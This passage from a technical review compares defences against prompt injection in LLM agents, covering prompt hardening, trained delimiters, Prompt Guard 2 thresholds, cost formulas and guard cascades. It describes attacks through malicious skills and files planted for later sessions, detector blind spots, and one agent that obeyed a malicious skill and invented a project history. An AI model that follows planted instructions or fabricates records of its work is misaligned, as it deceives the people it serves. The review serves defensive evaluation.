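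The same gap casts doubt on the finding that rewriting can make attacks more successful. ASR rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B, but the results without a defence seem to include the three easier tasks, and that difference could account for both increases.

All these rates also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each attack had succeeded. In a check against human reviewers, it missed 24 of 60 successful attacks. The sample deliberately included many hard-to-judge cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower. The true ASRs may still be higher than the table shows.

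Hardening did far better here than the safety paragraph in the SkillSonar experiment, which cut attacks by less than a fifth. The source of the attack may explain much of the difference. An agent reading a log or a web page can follow a rule to ignore instructions in files, but a skill is a file of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

### Trained models and command rules in INFUSE

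Nguyen and colleagues also tested two Llama models that Meta had trained with SecAlign, using 20 tasks. ASR fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's 74% reduction almost matches the 75% average for hardening. The models and tasks differed, so this doesn't show that the two defences are equally good, but a carefully written reminder is evidently a serious alternative to fine-tuning.

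Two rule-based defences, Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL, did not measurably reduce the attack success rate on any of five models. Progent allows only commands that fit the user's original task, and the simplified CaMeL restricts where data can go. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with results. The team had to adapt both defences to an agent that writes free-form commands, so the original versions might do better.

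The scoring may also be unfair to these rules. The judge counts an agent as compromised if an injection influenced its decisions, so an attack could count as successful even if the rules blocked the resulting command. This method is reasonable for testing whether a model resists injection but poor for testing a barrier that assumes the model will sometimes fail.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the agent software. When the team replayed 456 previously successful combinations of task and attack in Claude Code and Codex, only 22% succeeded again.

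### Handwritten prompts and learned delimiters

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (*LTBD*, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about handwritten prompts. They tested their own defence, Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters, which adds four new tokens to the model's input. Two mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction, and two mark the untrusted data.

Each token is a list of numbers that training can adjust, unlike an ordinary marker. For Llama 3 8B, the four lists contain about 16,000 numbers, and the model's 8 billion existing parameters don't change. The training set has about 51,000 tasks, half of them with injections added.

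For each task, y⁺ is the original model's reply to the clean version and y⁻ is its reply to the version with an injection. On tasks with injections, training adjusts the tokens to minimise

L = −log p(y⁺) − λ × log σ(β × [log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)])

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a reply when its input includes the new tokens, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for giving its normal reply, and the second penalises it when the reply to the injection is too likely by comparison. The constant λ, set to 0.3, controls the weight of that penalty, and β, set to 0.1, controls its sharpness. Clean tasks use only the first term.

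The table averages results across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. "Win rate" is how often a judge preferred the model's answer on a harmless task to GPT-4 Turbo's, so a large drop from the first row means the defence made the model less useful. The last three columns give the attack success rate (ASR) on different sets of injections.

| Defence | What was trained or tuned | Win rate | AlpacaFarm | SEP | CyberSecEval2 |
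|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 35% | 78% | 79% | 42% |
| Reminder | Nothing | 27% | 59% | 74% | 33% |
| Sandwich | Nothing | 30% | 68% | 64% | 40% |
| TextGrad | Wording of the prompt | 21% | 53% | 49% | 22% |
| DefensiveToken | Added tokens | 34% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| LTBD | Four delimiters | 36% | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| StruQ, full | The whole model | 28% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| StruQ, LoRA | Small added weights | 30% | 1% | 5% | 16% |
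| SecAlign, LoRA | Small added weights | 29% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

Zhao and colleagues class everything from the reminder to LTBD as "prompting-based", but the important distinction is whether a defence uses text or learned numbers. The reminder and the sandwich, which use text, left most attacks working. DefensiveToken and LTBD, which use learned numbers, stopped nearly all of them on AlpacaFarm and SEP. Both were trained on examples, so neither counts as a defence without training.

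TextGrad, which automatically optimises a written prompt, was the least consistent. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced ASR on AlpacaFarm to zero, but the win rate on SEP fell from 59.7% to 1.1%, so the model practically stopped giving useful answers. On Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, more than 97% of the AlpacaFarm attacks still succeeded.

The handwritten prompts did much worse here than hardening did in INFUSE. Hardening is a stronger prompt than a single reminder because it repeats its rule after every piece of material and brackets the user's task. The tests also differ in what they measure, since an attack in INFUSE has to influence an agent during a long task, while LTBD's tests count a reply that follows the injected instruction. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because hardening worked best on a model with 4 billion parameters.

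The position of the markers matters even when they are trained. Using the same simpler form of training for both placements, Zhao and colleagues found that 33.8% of the SEP attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded when all four learned tokens were at the start of the input, compared with 3.4% when the tokens were placed around the instruction and the data. This fits INFUSE's finding that even ordinary written markers helped all five models.

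LTBD's advantage over the fine-tuned models in usefulness is less certain than its advantage over handwritten prompts in security. The paper gives results for no defence, DefensiveToken and LTBD to two decimal places and most of the others to one, which suggests the two groups may come from separate sets of tests. If so, some of the gap in win rate between LTBD and the fine-tuned models could come from differences in setup. Small differences on CyberSecEval2 also mean little, because the scores imply that it has only 55 cases.

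Hardening, written markers and separate detectors work with a model rented through a text-only service, but LTBD, like steering, does not. Most of these tests use fixed sets of attacks, which tend to overstate how well a defence will hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Prompt Guard 2 before and after fine-tuning

Deployers can use a separate detector with a rented model, and Prompt Guard 2 is available to download ready-made. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested its larger version, 86M, in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They assembled 8,002 held-out documents, 4,004 with injections and 3,998 without. The harmless text came from eight sources, including emails, Wikipedia and datasets of chat instructions.

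At its default threshold of 0.5, the released classifier caught about 545 of the 4,004 injections (a recall of 0.136) and flagged three harmless documents (a false-positive rate of 0.0008). Its AUROC of 0.931 seems too high for a detector that missed about six in seven injections at that threshold.

This happens because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the documents. Suppose three documents with injections score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, while three harmless ones score 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Every injection ranks above every harmless document, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But a threshold of 0.5 catches only one of the three injections, while a threshold of 0.1 would catch them all with no false alarms.

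The real scores overlap more than this, but changing the threshold still helps a lot. Half of the injections in the test are of a newer kind that earlier detectors hadn't been trained on. Szczepaniak and colleagues report that Prompt Guard 2 caught 16.5% of these at the default threshold and 52.7% at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. A deployer could set that threshold using a collection of harmless documents, without any training. Catching all of these injections would have meant flagging 46% of the harmless documents.

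Meta's narrow definition of "malicious" is a more likely reason for the low recall than the newer kind of injection, because the published figures imply that the classifier caught only about 11% of the ordinary injections. Groq, a company that hosts the model, reports much better results for explicit override attempts. Its page *llama prompt guard 2 86m* lists a recall of 97.5% at 1% false positives, and an AUROC of 99.8% for English jailbreaks.

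The team then fine-tuned the classifier on 31,998 documents, going through the set three times.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC | False-positive rate on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 13.6% | 0.08% | 0.931 | 0% |
| After one pass | 87.6% | 0.05% | 0.990 | 0% |
| After two passes | 90.7% | 2.6% | 0.991 | 31.1% |
| After three passes | 92.9% | 4.7% | 0.991 | 47.2% |

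The first training pass produced most of the improvement. Further training raised recall slightly but also made the classifier treat Wikipedia text itself as suspicious. The final version has the highest F1, so a team choosing by F1 alone would pick a detector that flags nearly half of harmless Wikipedia articles. The version after one pass avoids this problem but catches only about a quarter to a third of the injections hidden in Wikipedia text.

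The gains would probably be smaller on new attacks, because every ordinary injection in the test also appears in the training material, either word for word or within a longer text. Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained detector's results on those items measure memorisation. The released classifier wasn't trained on this material, so the overlap doesn't affect its low recall.

They also tested the newer injections on agents in AgentDojo. The attack success rate (ASR) was 34.3% without a defence, 22.7% with the released Prompt Guard 2 at an adjusted threshold, and 7.5% with the fine-tuned version. Training the agent's own model with SecAlign stopped every ordinary injection, whereas the fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 left an ASR of 12.9%. SecAlign was less effective against the newer injections, with an ASR of 11.8%, or 9.6% after more training. The two defences have different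 weaknesses, which is a good argument for using both.

Meta's own test on AgentDojo was more favourable to the released classifier. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports that the classifier cut ASR by 57% from a baseline of 17.6%, which leaves about 7.6%, with a 1.5% loss of utility. Meta used different attacks, so this result doesn't contradict the weaker one.

### A claim of 96% false positives

Addagada (2026) reports in *Semalith v1.4* that the same 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 has almost the opposite problem. It catches nearly all attacks, according to the paper, but also flags 96% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents.

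| | Szczepaniak and colleagues | Addagada |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items | 3,998 documents and chat texts | 208 requests to agents |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Not given with the result |
| False-positive rate | 0.08% | 96% |
| Competing detector | DeFuse | Semalith |

The data could explain part of the difference. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes another detector whose threshold was meant to allow 5% false positives. The threshold worked on carefully selected prompts, but on messages from real users the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. That change is large, but much smaller than the one from 0.08% to 96%.

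Unusual agent requests can't be the whole explanation either, because Addagada also reports 98% false positives on ToxicChat, a set of chat messages, and half of the harmless sources in the other test were chat datasets. On a third benchmark, BeaverTails, his figures imply that 702 of 1,234 items are harmful and that Prompt Guard 2 classified 704 correctly, two more than a program that flagged everything would have.

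This pattern could come from a threshold close to zero or from reading the classifier's two labels the wrong way round. Either would also explain his near-perfect recall on openly harmful requests, many of which don't try to override instructions and so fall outside Meta's definition. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether either happened.

Addagada offers Semalith under an enterprise licence, so he has an interest in the comparison. He reports no false positives for Semalith on the same 208 requests, but that result is weaker than it looks because he also found 169 matches between its training data and the benchmark, which he reports as 0.22% of the training data. If each match involved a different request, about four fifths of the test requests had matches in the training data.

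Szczepaniak and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, but the low false-positive rate they reported for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't make their detector look better. Meta found a small loss of utility on AgentDojo, which also suggests that Prompt Guard 2 raises few false alarms, although Meta made the classifier and was scanning tool outputs instead of users' requests.

The 96% figure may still be right, because a trained detector can fail this badly on the AgentHarm requests. Addagada's own earlier models had a 96.5% false-positive rate on them, which he blames on artificial training examples. Neither paper tested Prompt Guard 2 on the other's data, and the conflict remains unresolved. An independent team could settle it by publishing the classifier's score for each of the 208 requests, since the classifier and the requests are both public.

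## Measurements of time, tokens and preparation cost

A detector that wrongly flags 96% of harmless requests is expensive even if it costs nothing to run, because the people it blocks complain, try again or leave. A cost comparison has to include the cost of these mistakes as well as what the deployer spends to prepare and run each guardrail.

### A formula for cost per request

The average cost of checking one request is

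C = F / N + r + f × b

- F is the cost of preparation, such as writing a policy, labelling examples, training and testing.
- N is the number of requests the guardrail checks before someone has to prepare it again.
- r is the cost of running one check.
- f is the false-positive rate on harmless traffic.
- b is the cost of one wrongful block.

The formula treats all traffic as harmless, which is nearly true of most services. It also leaves out missed attacks, so it works best for comparing guardrails that catch about the same share of attacks.

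Let T stand for a trained classifier and J for a prompted judge. If the classifier costs more to prepare, it becomes cheaper overall when

N > (F_T − F_J) / [(r_J − r_T) + (f_J − f_T) × b]

If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the classifier never becomes cheaper. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Trained classifier | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $5,000 | $500 |
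| Running one check | $0.0001 | $0.0005 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 3% |
| One wrongful block | $0.10 | $0.10 |

The break-even point is 4,500 / (0.0004 + 0.001), or about 3.2 million requests. A service with 100,000 requests a day would reach it in 32 days. If the policy changed every two weeks and each change required $5,000 of new work, the judge would stay cheaper.

False positives matter more than running costs here. If both guardrails had the same false-positive rate, the break-even point would rise to 11.25 million requests. If the classifier had the 3% rate and the judge the 2% rate, the classifier would never break even. Judges are also getting cheaper. At TypeSafe AI's price, a 1,000-token check with Jev costs less than half as much as running this classifier.

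In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) measured a much larger difference in false alarms. The test included 238 harmless questions in Chinese about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign website is a crime. Laya, a model with 322 million parameters that returns a decision without writing text, wrongly flagged 85 of them before fine-tuning and one afterwards. Both versions cost the same to run. If each wrongful block costs $0.10, $4,500 of extra preparation would pay for itself after 127,500 such questions. Most services receive far fewer questions that sound this alarming, so they would take longer to recover the money.

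### What preparation costs

The training run may be the cheapest part of preparing a classifier. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 GPU-hours to train a guard with 1 billion parameters, 60 for 3 billion and 120 for 8 billion. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, each run would cost between $72 and $360. These figures leave out the search for good training settings, and the runs started from GuardReasoner models that other researchers had already trained on the same examples.

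Labelling can take more time. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people read 1,275 difficult prompts, write down what each user was trying to achieve, and label the prompt safe or harmful. Some prompts had more than one reader, so there were 1,724 annotations in total. If each took two minutes, the work would take about 57 hours.

The accuracy gained from this work depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9 to 79.2, but that of Gemma-3-12B only from 80.2 to 80.8. GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge, scored 81.5, higher than all six ready-made guards in the comparison. The team's best model scored 83.6 after reinforcement learning on eight high-end GPUs, with a reward for describing the user's intent correctly. A deployer who already has a strong general model could therefore spend weeks on training to gain about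 two points, although the gain is larger for a small model.

Guardrails that need no training still require preparation. SkillSonar's search used 12 GPUs. For *SkillGuard*, two people independently inspected each test skill and listed the permissions it needed, an average of 7.4 per skill. Someone would have to check such a list whenever a skill changed.

### Why published latencies disagree

Ferrao and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 takes 7.44 milliseconds per prompt, while Liu and colleagues report 62 milliseconds. Both tested the version with 12 billion parameters, which generated between three and four tokens per prompt in each study.

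The main difference is probably batching, which means processing several prompts together. Ferrao and colleagues submitted all five benchmarks as a single run on one RTX 6000 Pro GPU, with software that starts a new prompt whenever there is room. Liu and colleagues processed eight inputs at a time and don't name the GPU. The table compares three guards that appear in both studies.

| Guard | Single large run: time | Tokens | F1 | Batches of eight: time | Tokens | F1 |
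|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.44 ms | 3.7 | 69.1 | 62 ms | 3.4 | 65.5 |
| WildGuard | 6.46 ms | 23.0 | 80.4 | 74 ms | 20.9 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 31.63 ms | 285.9 | 80.4 | 792 ms | 285.2 | 81.0 |

The F1 scores are for harmful prompts. The two studies use different mixes of benchmarks, so only scores from the same study are comparable. In both studies, Llama Guard 4 is clearly the least accurate of the three.

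Batching changes which guard is fastest. WildGuard is slightly faster than Llama Guard 4 in the first study's single large run and slower in the second study's batches of eight. GuardReasoner takes about four times as long as Llama Guard 4 in the first study and nearly 13 times as long in the second. A GPU can generate tokens for many prompts at once, so a large batch spreads the time spent on long explanations over many prompts.

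The 7.44 milliseconds is therefore best read as a rate of about 134 prompts a second, and a single user would probably wait longer for a verdict. Chen measured another model, CLM-8B, at 45.78 milliseconds for one request alone and 6.64 milliseconds per request in batches of 64. A full batch at that rate takes about 425 milliseconds, so a request in the batch could wait about nine times as long as it would alone. The batched figure is useful for deciding how many GPUs to buy, and the single-request figure for estimating how long a user waits.

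A guard can be slow even when its output is short. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, generated a single token but was the slowest guard in the large run, at 53.19 milliseconds, and had an F1 of 70.9. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B took 4.66 milliseconds in the same test and had an F1 of 79.1.

Fine-tuning doesn't make a model faster by itself, either. Ferrao and colleagues timed only trained guards, but Gemma-3-12B does nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token before and after fine-tuning. If it were prompted as a judge without fine-tuning and gave an equally short answer, it should take about as long as the trained version, which took 12.71 milliseconds. A trained classifier is usually faster because training makes a smaller model accurate enough to use.

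Small timing differences within a study can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues' REALGUARD replaces most of GuardReasoner's written reasoning with a few internal steps, in which the model feeds its hidden states back into itself. The 8-billion-parameter version took 56.83 milliseconds. A control version that skipped those steps took 67.70 milliseconds, although it had less to compute. Differences of about 10 milliseconds in this study may therefore come from the testing setup. kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds on yet another setup, so that figure doesn't show how its speed ranks among these guards.

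YuFeng-XGuard can provide written explanations without delaying every verdict. It writes the verdict first, in 33.80 milliseconds, and an explanation takes another 1,159 milliseconds if someone asks for it. Its F1 on requests was 80.2, within a point of GuardReasoner's.

### Tokens and delay in agents

Researchers often report the overhead of guardrails for agents in tokens, since providers charge by the token. *SkillGuard* checks a skill's permissions and has a small agent work out which permissions each shell command needs. It increased token use by an average of 24.7% across three agents, but its effect on running time varied much more.

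| Agent | Tokens | Time without guard | Time with guard | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | +23.9% | 190 s | 365 s | +92% |
| Gemini CLI | about +43% | 258 s | 343 s | +33% |
| Claude Code | +7.1% | 338 s | 193 s | −43% |

Gemini CLI's token increase is an estimate that assumes 24.7% is the simple average of the three token increases. The paper reports a 42.3% increase in time for Gemini CLI, but the published averages imply 33%.

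Codex CLI took longer because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal, whereas Claude Code tended to stop. In one case, an unguarded agent followed a malicious skill's instructions and spent 1,184 seconds inventing a project history, while a guarded agent reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible. Savings like these come from avoiding an attack, so a deployer shouldn't expect them on harmless work.

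The blocks also reduced the number of legitimate tasks Codex CLI completed, from 40 of 41 without the guard to 32 with it. The other two agents completed as many as before. Across all three agents, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for attacks written to blend in with a skill and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones.

Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, found a wider gap between token use and running time. In their attacks, one malicious skill writes an instruction or a false claim into a saved file, and another leads the agent to act on it in a later session. Their guard, SkillRelayGuard, tells the agent which skills influenced a file. Before certain operations, such as submitting a document, a separate model (GPT-5.4) compares the proposed operation with the user's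 task and the original documents.

SkillRelayGuard used an average of 27,300 tokens and 91.5 seconds per case, which was 4.3% of all tokens and 40.2% of the running time. These percentages are shares of totals that include the guard, so they look smaller than SkillGuard's figures, which are increases over a baseline. Compared with the rest of the work in the same runs, SkillRelayGuard added about 4.5% to the tokens and 67% to the time. With Codex CLI, it took half of the total running time.

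The guard processed about 300 tokens a second, while the agent processed about 4,500, probably because the agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. Those repeated input tokens raise the agent's count, but a model can process them in parallel and often reuse earlier work. A guard that writes out its reasons produces tokens one at a time, and the agent has to wait for them.

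Using fewer tokens doesn't reduce delay in proportion either. REALGUARD's 8-billion-parameter version used 1/167 as many reasoning steps as GuardReasoner used reasoning tokens, but it was only 14 times faster because it still had to read the input and write the verdict. Token use can also fall because a model leaves work unfinished, which is probably what happened when GPT-5.4 used 35% fewer tokens with SkillSonar.

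SkillRelayGuard may be worth the delay, because it reduced ASR from 69.5% to 10.9% and raised task completion from 79.6% to 87.5%. Most of the protection comes from the review. In a test with Codex CLI, ASR was 77.4% without a defence, 73.3% with only the information about files, 25.9% with only the review and 17.4% with both. Liao and colleagues don't report separate times for the two parts, so a deployer can't tell how much time dropping one would save.

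### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap check decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a more expensive check. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of requests goes on to the second, then

expected cost = c₁ + p × c₂

If the first check takes 10 milliseconds, the second takes 100, and 15% of requests need both, the average is 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 25 milliseconds. *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model with a fast and a slow mode, gives the break-even condition for such a cascade. Applied to time, the cascade is faster on average than always running the second check if the share of requests that need both is below 1 − c₁ / c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the times the two checks take, which is 90% in this example.

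The average doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. As *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out, a request that goes on to the second model has to wait for both. In this example, the average is 25 milliseconds, but 15% of users wait 110, so the service would miss a limit of 100 milliseconds for those users.

A cascade also has to pass on the right cases. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) gives a formula for its error rate:

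E = q × f × u + (1 − q) × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × s × u

Here q is how often the first check is right and u is how often the second is wrong. The letter f now stands for the share of the first check's correct answers that go to the second check, and s for the share of its wrong answers that do. The middle term, which counts mistakes that never reach the second check, is usually the largest.

Suppose the first check is right 90% of the time and the second is wrong 4% of the time. If the cascade sends 10% of the first check's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones to the second check, the second check handles 15% of requests and the final error rate is 4.6%. If the cascade instead sends 15% of each, the second check handles the same share of requests, but the error rate is 9.1%, only slightly below the 10% of the first check alone. The formula also assumes that the second check is as accurate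 on doubtful cases as on clear ones, which is probably too optimistic.

In one of CT0's tests, the fast mode was more accurate when it was confident. Cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, which were 15% of the total, went to the slow mode. The fast mode was 99.6% accurate on the rest, compared with 94.8% on all cases. But on another task, the cascade scored 8 points lower than the better of the two modes alone. Attackers have a particular reason to look for harmful prompts that the first check confidently classifies as safe, because those prompts never reach the second check.

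The band of doubtful scores, which are sent to a second check, should be sized to suit the alarm threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which tests guards that run on ordinary processors, gives the example of a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 forwards scores from 0.10 to 0.20, but a margin of 0.15 forwards everything from 0 to 0.30. That could include most harmless requests, and the second check then takes up most of the running time.

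*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) combined a classifier that reads a model's activations with a language model that takes more compute to run. Beyond a certain point, passing more queries from the classifier to the language model increased the error rate. Most of the confidence intervals overlapped, however, so the results can't reliably rank the different combinations.

### COGNIT-Guard's measured cascade

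COGNIT-Guard is a cascade whose first check isn't actually lightweight. It runs a conventional word-based classifier on an ordinary processor (CPU) and sends doubtful cases to the fine-tuned Laya model on an NPU, a chip designed for neural networks. Both stages are trained, but the same arithmetic would apply to a cascade that ended in a prompted judge.

| Setup | Mean time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
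| NPU model alone | 21.77 ms | 23.44 ms |
| Live cascade | 41.63 ms | 76.25 ms |

In a live test of 130 queries, the CPU decided 123 and passed the other seven, or 5.4%, to the NPU. The CPU stage takes an average of 38.91 milliseconds and the NPU takes 21.77, so the formula predicts a mean of 38.91 + 0.054 × 21.77, or about 40 milliseconds, which is close to the measured mean. Using the CPU first cannot save time here, because the CPU stage alone takes longer than the NPU. Sending every query straight to the NPU would have taken about half as long.

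The paper also gives a time of 14.27 milliseconds for the cascade, but this counts only the models' own computation. Most of the CPU time goes to splitting the text into words and comparing it with stored documents, which every new prompt requires. The classifier then takes only 10.5 milliseconds.

The cascade saves NPU capacity because only 5.4% of queries reach the NPU. One chip could serve about 18 times as much traffic if there were enough CPUs for the first stage. The cascade may suit a company with spare CPUs and few NPUs but be a poor choice for one with a strict delay limit. Chen cites a typical limit of under 50 milliseconds and applies it to the mean. The cascade's mean is within that limit, but at least 5% of its queries took more than 76 milliseconds.

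The CPU classifier alone was about 95.4% accurate on the main test of 607 prompts and wrongly flagged 5.9% of the harmless ones. The fine-tuned NPU model was 98.85% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.42% of the harmless prompts. The live cascade classified 129 of 130 queries correctly, with no false alarms, but this sample is too small to show that the cascade is as accurate as the NPU model.

### Choosing by what is scarce

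| Scarce resource | Options to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | A ready-made classifier for common harms; a prompted judge for an unusual policy | The classifier may not fit the policy, and the judge may be slow |
| Memory for a second model | Rules for tool calls, or a guard skill that uses the agent's own model | Rules miss unlisted cases, and a skill adds tokens |
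| Tokens | Rules, or a small classifier outside the agent | The classifier needs its own memory |
| Time | Rules for fixed patterns, or a classifier that reads the text once and writes no reasoning | Neither explains its decision in detail |

Training a small guard takes a few dozen GPU-hours, which a deployer without the hardware can rent, so a shortage of labelled examples is often the bigger obstacle. Renting a prompted judge also avoids the memory problem, but it sends users' text to another company and adds network delay.

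Some deployers lack several of these resources at once. For example, the owner of a robot with little memory and a strict delay limit could train a small encoder such as LeanGuard on a rented machine, then install it on the robot.
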